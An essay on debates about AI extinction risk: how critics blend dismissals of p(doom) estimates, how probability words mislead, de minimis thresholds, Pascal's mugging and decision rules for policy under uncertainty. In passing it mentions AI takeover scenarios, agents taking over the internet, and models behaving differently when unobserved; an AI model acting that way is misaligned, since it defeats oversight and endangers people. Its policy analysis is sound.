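Harford jokes that anyone who finds AI extinction too tangled to think about can "just make up a number and call it P(doom)". A little later he reports some low numbers from AIRO's AI models. He offers them "for what it's worth" and adds that readers may or may not find them reassuring, so he hasn't contradicted himself. But a hurried reader could conclude both that the numbers are worthless and that the risk is below 0.5%. Other critics mix two or three kinds of dismissal less carefully, and people often respond to them as if there were only one.

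A critic can consistently make all three claims if each is a fallback for the one before, as when a lawyer argues that her client wasn't in the building and that, even if he was, he didn't take the money. The critic can say that the question of extinction by AI is badly framed, that nobody could estimate the answer even if the question were a good one, and that if people insist on using estimates, the low ones are better. But it is inconsistent to argue that all the estimates are worthless and then offer a low one as reassurance.

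### Critics who make several claims at once

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, published *Prophecy*, a book on prediction, in 2026. The Irish Times quotes a passage from it alongside two forecasts. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of the population by 2100. Véliz writes that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", and in the next sentence that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless".

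Someone who was clueless in the strict sense couldn't say which forecast was closer to the true probability, but Véliz needs to know very little to say so. If we ignore the different events and dates, any probability below about 16% is nearer to 2.1% than to 30.5%, so even Hubinger's 10% would fit. If we measure closeness by ratios, the limit is 8%. Véliz can therefore be almost as ignorant as she claims and still be right about the superforecasters.

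After Hubinger's post, Véliz (2026) raised different objections in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*. She called the September warnings "Terminator rehashed" and suggested asking whether the 10% was "a number pulled out of thin air". She also rejected the question, arguing that we should ask how dangerous the people and companies behind AI are, rather than how dangerous AI is. These objections are compatible with what she wrote in the book, since a person can dislike a question and still have a hunch about the answer. But only the sentence about the superforecasters gives a reason to think extinction is unlikely, because everything in the September post could be true even if the risk were 40%.

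Both Véliz and the columnist who interviewed her also changed the forecast they were criticising. They discuss a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline of the end of the decade. The columnist then reassures readers that humanity's odds of reaching 2030 are almost 90%, which relies on the number Véliz had just told them to distrust.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject all such numbers, are more careful, but in one aside they may seem to give an estimate of their own. When Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

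Narayanan and Kapoor haven't estimated the risk, because 0.015% is their threshold for optimism. I can say I'd only call someone very tall if they were over six foot five without knowing how tall your brother is. Narayanan and Kapoor might put the risk at 0.001% or 5%, or have no figure in mind, and the threshold would make equal sense. It is a demanding threshold, since the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 25 times too high to qualify and Noah Smith's old figure of 0.1% is also too high, though LeCun's is low enough.

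Their preference for the superforecasters over the AI experts is also consistent, because they present it as a fallback. They say that if we give the estimates any weight, we should choose those of trained forecasters, who have tended to do better than specialists in past research. They add that even these may be "vast overestimates". They focus on overestimates because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reason to examine high estimates more closely, but it doesn't make them more likely to be wrong.

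Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in the comments whether uncertainty doesn't also weaken the case against restrictions. It doesn't rule out the claim that restrictions increase the risk, because that claim is about the direction of an effect. We can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how many people die on the roads. But whether a precaution is necessary usually depends on how great the danger is without it, so someone who can't choose between 0.01% and 10% usually can't say whether restrictions are necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions are unnecessary because other policies would protect us as well with fewer downsides. They would then have to defend those policies at high levels of risk as well as low ones.

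*No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) makes all three kinds of dismissal without presenting any as a fallback. It opens by declaring that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind". It then quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who thinks extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. Near the end, it calls Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk a "science-fictional claim". Vermeer's objection also counts against the column's opening denial, since a confident forecast of survival depends on assumptions about how events will unfold too.

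The same column shows how a refusal to quantify can turn into a low estimate within one sentence. According to the columnist, Vermeer and his colleagues wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought the threats probably should be. The first phrase sets no upper limit on the probability, while the second implies that it is very low. In support, the column quotes the researchers' view that anyone attempting to cause extinction would have to "overcome significant constraints". Such constraints would make extinction difficult to bring about, but its probability also depends on how capable future AI becomes and on who tries.

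Sometimes the critic's position is clear and only the vocabulary is misleading. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "Completely Unquantifiable" and says that forecasts like Hubinger's are, for now, science fiction. Here that phrase means that the percentages are invented, though elsewhere it may mean that extinction is impossible, that the idea came from films or that it distracts us. In the next item on his list, the writer warns that it would be "unwise to discount these fears completely", so he is refusing to quantify a danger that he takes seriously.

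A headline can also make a refusal to quantify the risk look like a low estimate. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the numbers are beside the point, but anyone who sees only the headline will think he puts the probability at zero.

Prakash Narayanan, who actually puts the risk at zero, counts other people's doubts as support. In his debate with Shapira, he said that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050, that all economists agree with him, and that Tyler Cowen does too. Most of those four billion have probably never considered the question, and not believing in doom is different from being certain it won't happen. Smith is an economist, but he had given about 10% on the same podcast in March. Cowen recommends radical agnosticism, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero.

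Readers can easily make this mistake about Cowen. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with another economist, introduces a statement by Pinker with the words "my view is not far from his". Pinker places the worriers' discussions in "the theater of the imagination", which sounds like a category claim. He also accuses them of adding "one dubious assumption after another", which is a reason to expect a small probability when we multiply the steps together. Cowen's own argument is different from both: the future is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. But a reader who learns that Pinker's view is close to the blog's will reasonably treat all three arguments as one.

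### Turning answers into percentages

Defenders of high estimates also merge the three, often by asking for a number. Shapira asks his guests "What's your P(Doom)?" and calls it the most important question of his show. A guest who thinks the question has no good answer must either dispute the question or make up a figure. Shapira has complained that more than a third of his guests don't accept that the probability is between 10% and 90%. He says they either get stuck on elementary points about probability or name a value he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. He also thinks their views on policy often follow from this. The grouping helps an interviewer see which guests share his starting point, but it puts people who think the risk is tiny together with people who haven't said how large it is.

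Lists of p(doom) figures do something similar. One widely read list has entries for 39 people, and several began as remarks.

| Person | What they said | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Grady Booch | Equivalent to all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner | c. 0% |
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | <0.01% |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
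| Demis Hassabis | "Worth researching really carefully" | >0% |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90% | 10–90% |

Booch's entry is fair. The entries for Altman and Hassabis are accurate but almost uninformative, since ">0%" covers everything from one in a trillion to near certainty. In a column of percentages, a few rows from Marc Andreessen's 0%, ">0%" looks like a very small number, although both men had said that the risk deserved serious attention. Karnofsky was describing which opinions he finds reasonable if someone develops very powerful AI soon, and he didn't give his own. Yudkowsky appears at more than 95% although he refused to give a polite percentage.

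The list has no rows for people who simply refuse to give an estimate, such as Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen. Anyone who uses it to see what informed people think of the risk will miss the view that nobody can estimate it. The editors put some of the original remarks in notes, so a patient reader can work out what Altman and Hassabis meant. An extra column for the kind of answer would make this easier and leave room for people who decline to give an estimate.

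### What "remote" and "unlikely" mean to other people

Interviewers reasonably want numbers, because words for probability are unreliable. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard suspected that splitting a uranium atom might release neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to mention this to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" As Szilard later told the story, he and Rabi went to ask what Fermi meant, and Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", Fermi said, "Ten per cent." Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

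Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would work and taking precautions. They were therefore arguing about how to act on a 10% chance, but nobody could have known that until Rabi asked for the number. Fermi later built the first nuclear reactor, which started up in December 1942. His success doesn't make other 10% forecasts more likely to come true, but it shows that Alexander had good reason to ask what Cowen meant by a "distant possibility".

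In 1951, Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, helped write an intelligence report that described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds this meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

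Kent proposed a remedy in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. He gave each phrase a numerical range, so that "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. He also wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility", and to use "possible" alone for things they couldn't rule out but couldn't put odds on. Under his rules, a refusal to quantify would have had its own word, distinguishing it from a low estimate. Some of his colleagues disliked the scheme.

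Later research suggests that a published scale isn't enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has one like Kent's. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" meant below 10%. In a 2009 study, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from that report and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. The volunteers' answers differed considerably from the official meanings, even when they had the scale in front of them. They tended to place both phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the range next to the phrase.

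If people read statements about AI the same way, a critic who says "very unlikely" and means one in a million will sound far less confident than he is. That would make statements of tiny probability sound more like refusals to give one. The experiments used claims about the climate, and nobody in them had to interpret "one in a million", so the size of the effect could be different for AI.

Phrases that suggest the same probability can also lead people to different decisions. In a 1999 experiment, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it if there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did if its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean roughly 30%, but "some possibility" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "uncertain"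 to the chance that it won't. "We can't rule out extinction" and "extinction is very uncertain" may differ in the same way. A person who refuses to quantify the risk could honestly say either, and listeners would probably hear the first as a warning and the second as a dismissal.

### Inferring a belief from a policy

Listeners also fill in what a speaker leaves out. If your neighbour asks whether the ice on a pond is safe and you say nobody can tell, she will assume you have no special reason to expect it to break, because you would have mentioned one. If you then walk out onto the ice, she will conclude you think it is safe. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. People assume a speaker is trying to be helpful, and work out what the speaker must believe for the answer to be helpful.

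People use all three statements to oppose the same measures, above all a pause in AI development. Someone who hears "nobody can put a number on it" from an opponent of a pause therefore concludes, as the neighbour did, that the opponent thinks AI is safe. This inference is often right. Suppose that of 100 people who oppose a pause, 70 think extinction is very unlikely, 20 think nobody can estimate it and 10 think the question is confused. A worrier who assumes that all 100 think extinction is very unlikely will be right about 70 of them, which is often enough never to notice a problem. But the worrier's usual reply is useless with the other 30.

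The listener's own opinions matter too. When Budescu, Por and Broomell tested a sample of Americans in 2012, interpretations of the same IPCC phrases varied with readers' politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that a convinced worrier and a convinced sceptic may hear different probabilities in the same remark about AI.

Critics have a simpler reason to treat the three as one. A critic who only wants a reason to reject a pause can use any of the three statements without deciding which to believe. They can choose whichever best answers the person they are arguing with: the superforecasters' numbers against Hubinger's number, the lack of precedents against someone who quotes a survey, and *The Terminator* against someone who describes a robot army. People do this in most political arguments, and it needn't be dishonest. But such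 a critic may never have asked which statement they would keep if they could keep only one.

### A reply that answers only one of them

Shapira's complaint about Bayesian reasoning, which he had wrongly aimed at Narayanan and Kapoor, did fit Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, whom he debated later in 2024 in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* The two host a podcast called *Increments* and follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them. On that view, we should criticise Hubinger's explanation of how AI would kill us, and attaching 10% to it adds nothing. Shapira rightly argued with them about the foundations of probability and how people predict elections, since that was what they disagreed about.

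Narayanan and Kapoor already accept such probabilities and are asking for evidence. In the preface to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that p(doom) figures are "not the result of a validated model or method". To answer them, Shapira would have to produce such a method or argue that governments can act without one.

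LeCun has already compared extinction with an asteroid strike, so he wouldn't need to be told that it can have a probability either. Shapira would have to show LeCun that his number is too low, perhaps by finding a route to extinction he hasn't considered. If Shapira persuaded Véliz that every possible event has a probability, she could still reply that he was asking about the machines when he should be asking about the companies. He would need to convince her that the machines could be dangerous even in the hands of people with good intentions.

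Critics waste their replies in the same way. Hinton himself says his 10% is a gut feeling, so pointing this out won't stop him from wanting governments to be cautious. Quoting the superforecasters' 0.38% to the Talking Points Memo writer would be no more effective, since that writer ridicules both high and low odds and still takes the danger seriously.

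## What should a government do if each of the three statements is right?

If LeCun's old upper limit is correct and AI has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, the expected toll among the 8.2 billion people alive is 820,000 deaths. No single government is responsible for all of them, but the American share would be about 34,000, somewhat fewer than die on American roads in a year. Governments spend heavily on road safety, so a minister who accepts the 0.01% figure needs another reason to do nothing about the risk.

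The minister could say that precautions cost too much. A measure that removes a tenth of this risk is worth up to $82 billion to the world, by the break-even formula at $1 million per life. That would justify a lot of testing and monitoring, but not a ban that costs trillions in lost growth.

Some people would be content with a risk this low. Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur whose p(doom) is 10%, explained in Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* how he hopes to bring it down to that level. He and LeCun may find the same level of risk acceptable and disagree only about the current level.

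The minister could also argue that AI will protect us from other dangers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that AI might produce vaccines against engineered viruses or help to prevent an asteroid strike, and that holding it back could deprive us of these defences. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which Kosonen (2022) cites in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, allow a rough check. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If AI removed a hundredth of that, it would lower the total risk by about 0.03 percentage points, three times the risk AI adds if that risk is 0.01%. Asteroids hardly matter, because Ord puts their risk at one in a million, and removing it entirely would offset only a hundredth of the risk from AI.

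This is a good argument against delay for someone who already thinks the probability of extinction from AI is tiny, provided that AI helps people make vaccines more than it helps them make viruses. The argument fails at Hubinger's estimate of 10%, because AI would then add more risk than it could remove by ending pandemics.

### Can a government ignore a small enough risk?

Lawyers call a risk de minimis if it is too small to bother with. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes cut-offs for such risks as widespread in American regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often use a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer over a lifetime. An extinction risk of 0.01% gives each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it, which is a hundred times that cut-off.

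Philosophers have proposed general thresholds below which a probability can be treated as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable men of that age don't worry about it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought nobody would worry about. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) ignores the chance of fifty tails in a row, which puts his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he lets other people choose theirs within reason.

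| Threshold | Probability | Expected deaths if extinction is exactly this likely |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 57,000 |
| American cancer cut-off | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 0.000004 |

LeCun's "under 0.01%" falls just below Buffon's threshold, so a government following Buffon's rule could ignore the risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is far above all four thresholds. Only a probability as small as the one in Grady Booch's oxygen comparison is below Monton's threshold.

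Buffon was thinking of one man's attitude to his own death. In a town of a million such men, about a hundred would die every day, and the council would have to plan for those deaths. A defender of thresholds can fairly answer that extinction is different because the deaths would all happen together. A 0.01% risk of extinction leaves a 99.99% chance that nobody dies, which is very different from losing 820,000 people for certain.

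But the threshold doesn't work well even for Buffon's man. If he ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, by the end of the year he has ignored a chance of about 3.6%, and he may have died without making a will. Kosonen shows that anyone can make a risk fall below the threshold by dividing it up like this. The chance that an asteroid kills everyone between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour.

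A government could ignore Hubinger's 10% just as easily by considering each hour of the decade separately. A decade has about 87,700 hours, so if he is right, the average chance of extinction in any given hour is about 1 in 880,000, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. To get below Monton's threshold, the government would have to divide the decade into slices of less than two millionths of a second.

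The natural remedy is to apply the threshold to the total risk, but it isn't obvious which risks to include in the total. The risk of extinction from AI is itself only part of the risk from all causes. If a government faced 2,000 independent threats, each with a 1 in 12,000 chance of killing everyone, Buffon's rule would let it ignore every one of them, even though the combined risk would be about 15%.

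Precautions raise the same problem. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose 50,000 systems each have a 1 in 12,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance of success is about 98%. But if each operator treats 1 in 12,000 as zero and wants to save the cost of a launch, nobody fires.

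Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold either leads people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as somebody's certain death, or is unusable by people with limited time and information. The first could happen if a factory gave each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. A regulator who applied the threshold to each person separately would ignore the risk, although about a hundred people would die.

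Kosonen considers a more plausible version of the rule, in which we rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. Dividing up the outcomes no longer helps, because it doesn't change the ranking. But this version may not let a government ignore extinction either. If there is a real chance of a future worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, extinction isn't at the end of the ranking and the government has to count it, however unlikely it is. A government can leave extinction out only if it thinks there is almost no chance of anything worse.

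Kosonen also admits that people who follow this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what we do or leads to circular preferences, like preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

Thresholds make more sense as a way to save attention. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that any movement might break an atom and set off a nuclear explosion. The child had to ignore that possibility or sit still all day. A regulator with thousands of food additives to check needs some rule about which to study first, and a one-in-a-million cut-off is reasonable. But this doesn't justify ignoring extinction by AI, because ministers are already paying attention to it.

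### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

People who want a threshold usually fear letting a tiny probability of something enormous decide everything. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so it outweighs any finite loss.

Nick Bostrom showed in 2009 that the reward doesn't have to be infinite. In his story, a man in an alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but the promised reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value, and if it didn't, the man could promise more. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story.

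In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, whatever its probability.

This criticism is fair when applied to someone who puts the probability at one in a billion. The $100 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk would then save an average of 1.6 of the people now alive, at $61 billion each. Its supporters would have to count people who don't exist yet to justify it. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, which Kosonen cites as a conservative estimate, the measure would save 20,000 lives on average. If the number is 10²⁴, it would save 200 trillion. Supporters can therefore strengthen their case without learning anything about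 AI, by imagining that our descendants will settle more planets, much as the mugger can raise his offer.

At a credence of 10%, the same measure saves an expected 164 million people at about $610 each. This estimate counts only people now alive, so the possible loss is capped at 8.2 billion deaths and can't be inflated by adding future generations. A 10% risk is also too high for the Pascal's mugging objection to apply, since Pascal would be right to hand over his wallet if the mugger had a 10% chance of telling the truth.

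Narayanan and Kapoor agree that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would imply drastic policies, perhaps including a halt to AI development. They write that this is why it matters so much that no method supports the estimates. That is an objection to the 1% figure, not to multiplying it by the number of lives. A critic who accuses Hubinger of Pascal's reasoning has to first show that the real probability is tiny.

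The mathematician Timothy Gowers did a similar calculation in October 2026 in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, which explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and then announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

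The figure of eight million lives is right only if he means that the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save 820,000 lives on average, and removing a thousandth of LeCun's 0.01% would save 820. Someone who shares LeCun's view can't accept the eight million figure, because a risk of 0.01% can't fall by 0.1 points.

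Gowers's argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone is ten times Buffon's threshold. But it is doubtful whether the institute can make that much difference. Nobody could measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk, and Tsimerman himself expects that a treaty to slow AI would do far more. Gowers doesn't claim to know how large the risk is. He argues that his uncertainty and the stakes together are a reason to get more people thinking about it.

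For a single donor, the case for AI safety can depend on counting future generations even when the risk isn't tiny. Kosonen uses estimates in which AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of that risk. A $10,000 donation then saves about 0.8 of a life among people now alive, while the same money spent on malaria nets saves about 2.5. So at 0.1%, donors who care only about people now alive should buy the nets. At 10%, if $1 billion still removes a hundredth of the risk, $10,000 of safety work saves 82 lives.

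### Choosing without a probability

If the practical refusers are right, no estimate is good enough to use, but a government still has to choose a policy. In the invented example below, it can leave AI companies alone, make them pass safety tests before each release, or ban the most advanced systems. The points combine the benefits of AI with the expected harm under each policy. The last three columns give the average result for three probabilities that AI is dangerous.

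| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous | Average at 0.001% | Average at 10% | Average at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −10 | −230 |
| Safety tests | 90 | −300 | 90 | 51 | −27 |
| Ban | 0 | −50 | 0 | −5 | −15 |

Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Here that is the ban, whose worst result is −50. The rule ignores how likely the worst result is, so a person who always followed it would never cross a road, because they might be hit by a car.

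The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for his principles of justice, thought it rational only under certain conditions. According to *Breaking the Legend* (2010), we must be unable to know the probabilities, and the worst result of the cautious choice must be good enough that we aren't eager for more. Refusers would say that AI meets the first condition. As for the second, life without advanced AI might be good enough for a healthy person but not for a patient waiting for a new drug. Maximin also gives no answer if the ban might not work, because then the worst result of every policy is that everyone dies.

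The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The government starts with a range of probabilities, finds each policy's lowest average result within that range, and picks the policy whose lowest average is highest. The cautious person in Chandler's reply to Elga bets this way. If the range runs from 0.001% to 30%, all the lowest averages are in the 30% column, and the ban wins with −15. If the range stops at 10%, the tests win with 51. The bottom of the range makes no difference in this example, so a government that follows the rule bases its choice on the highest risk estimate it can't exclude.

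Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term planning, means looking for a policy that does reasonably well under many assumptions. One way to judge this is by regret, the number of points by which a policy falls short of the best choice for a given probability. For any probability from 0.001% to 30%, the tests fall at most 12 points short, while the ban can fall 100 short and having no restrictions can fall 215 short. So a government that uses this method chooses the tests, even if it can't rule out a probability of 30%.

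All three rules still require judgement, because the points are guesses too. If all the losses in the dangerous column were a hundred times larger, which many people would think more realistic for extinction, all three rules would favour the ban. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, the ban might score −1,200 instead of −50 when AI is dangerous. It would then be worse than no restrictions in both columns, so no sensible rule would favour it.

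Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This advice resembles robust decision-making but is stricter. The tests in the table fail the second condition because they make the outcome ten points worse when AI is harmless. Fire insurance would fail it too, since it isn't worth buying for a house that can't burn.

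The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high. None of the three policies in the table does so both when the risk is high and when it is low. Better cybersecurity might, because it would prevent enough ordinary crime to pay for itself and would also make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers. A government should adopt such policies however likely it thinks extinction is. But they may not be enough to deal with a large risk, in which case the government has to decide whether to pay for protection it may not need.

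### Who has to prove their case?

Narayanan and Kapoor's condition reflects their view that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, which is why they examine high estimates so closely. They would want low estimates examined in the same way if anyone proposed restrictions because of them.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) describes the precautionary principle as increasingly important in international treaties since the 1980s. The principle states that if an activity can lead to a catastrophe for human health or the environment, governments should act to prevent it even before science has fully established cause and effect. Applied to AI, this would shift the burden of proof to the companies, restricting them until they can show that their systems are safe.

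The principle is hard to apply when the precaution might also be catastrophic. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who wants many people to have access to powerful AI, argues that the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says he might change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". For Naam, then, the burden of proof depends on how the two dangers compare, and comparing them requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

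Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that controversial beliefs can't justify restrictions doesn't clearly favour AI companies. The belief that advanced AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and if it is wrong, people who rejected it will die along with everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better justification to forbid something than a company needs to take a risk. That answer is much less persuasive when the company is risking other people's lives rather than its own money.

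It would be more reasonable to ask for stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions. A government needs little proof to require companies to report dangerous incidents, because the rule is a small burden and easy to repeal, but it needs much more to ban a technology that might cure diseases.

### The climate scenarios of 2001

Climate researchers have already argued about whether to give governments a range of futures without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. The following year, it used them to project global warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

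Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that governments needed to know how likely the high figures were. He argued that if the experts didn't provide probabilities, the people who used the scenarios would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, and that we can't repeat the development of a society. They feared that experts' guesses would hide how uncertain the future was.

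Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. That summer, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that, without policies to limit emissions, warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Many researchers and journalists later described the highest of a newer set of scenarios as "business as usual", although its designers had not said it was the most likely. If all AI experts refused to give numbers, ministers would probably supply their own in the same way.

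But Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions depend on political choices nobody can forecast reliably. Governments found ways to plan without settling the argument. England's Environment Agency prepared several possible sequences of flood defences for the Thames estuary and can switch between them depending on how fast the sea rises.

A government could plan for AI in a similar way, by deciding now what it will do if a test shows that an AI system can make a dangerous virus without skilled human help. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond more quickly to new evidence. But an AI system might acquire a dangerous ability before anyone tests for it, whereas the sea rises slowly and visibly. The government would therefore have to set its triggers early, at abilities well short of the dangerous ones.

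### If the scenario is fiction

If extinction by AI is only a story, a government gains nothing from measures whose only purpose is to prevent it. It should focus on the present instead. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* proposes asking who controls the infrastructure, who approves each use of AI, who checks the results, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

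The answers may still lead to strict rules. The Persuasion article calls runaway superintelligence a science-fiction trope, but says governments should develop the expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. Breakthrough Journal gives little credence to machines with motives of their own, but points out that software can do terrible damage without them.

People who expect superintelligence soon want some of the same policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself. The table compares four measures under each of the three statements.

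| Measure | Extinction has a 0.01% chance | Nobody can give a usable probability | Extinction by AI is fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, even if the extinction risk is negligible | Worthwhile against ordinary bioterrorism |
| Independent audits of powerful models | Worthwhile at a moderate cost | Worthwhile for a government that wants a robust policy | Worthwhile if auditors look for present harms |
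| Human control of power grids | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, since ordinary software errors can cause blackouts | Worthwhile against blackouts |
| Ban on the most advanced systems | Too expensive if it costs trillions | Depends on the decision rule and on what a ban would do | Worthwhile only if it prevents enough present harm |

People who agree on a measure can still disagree about its details. An auditor who checks whether a model discriminates against job applicants may never find out whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. A law on audits would have to require both kinds of test to address both concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating AI-assisted bioweapons as a problem to solve through alignment, because they see AI as amplifying existing dangers. They would put more of the money into defences outside the AI system, which would work against any attacker.

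Narayanan and Kapoor develop this view in their October 2026 call for a "big tent" safety movement. They believe that most warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that they distract from better-supported dangers. The summer's attacks by AI agents, for example, received far less coverage than Coxon's resignation. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the people who issue the warnings that governments badly neglect catastrophic risks. They say that cybersecurity specialists have no tradition of studying how the whole internet might fail, and that Amodei's fear of agents taking it over deserves at least some study.

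Supporters of these measures also need votes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, although many say they are concerned when asked directly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in April 2026 that the field may need broader support to get what it wants. A coalition of Ball's readers and Hubinger's would be larger than either group alone, and its members could support DNA screening without agreeing on p(doom).

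Even so, governments may not listen more closely if campaigners stop talking about extinction. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation for pandemics since the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The panels had good evidence and didn't need to mention superintelligence, yet governments never carried out most of the recommendations.
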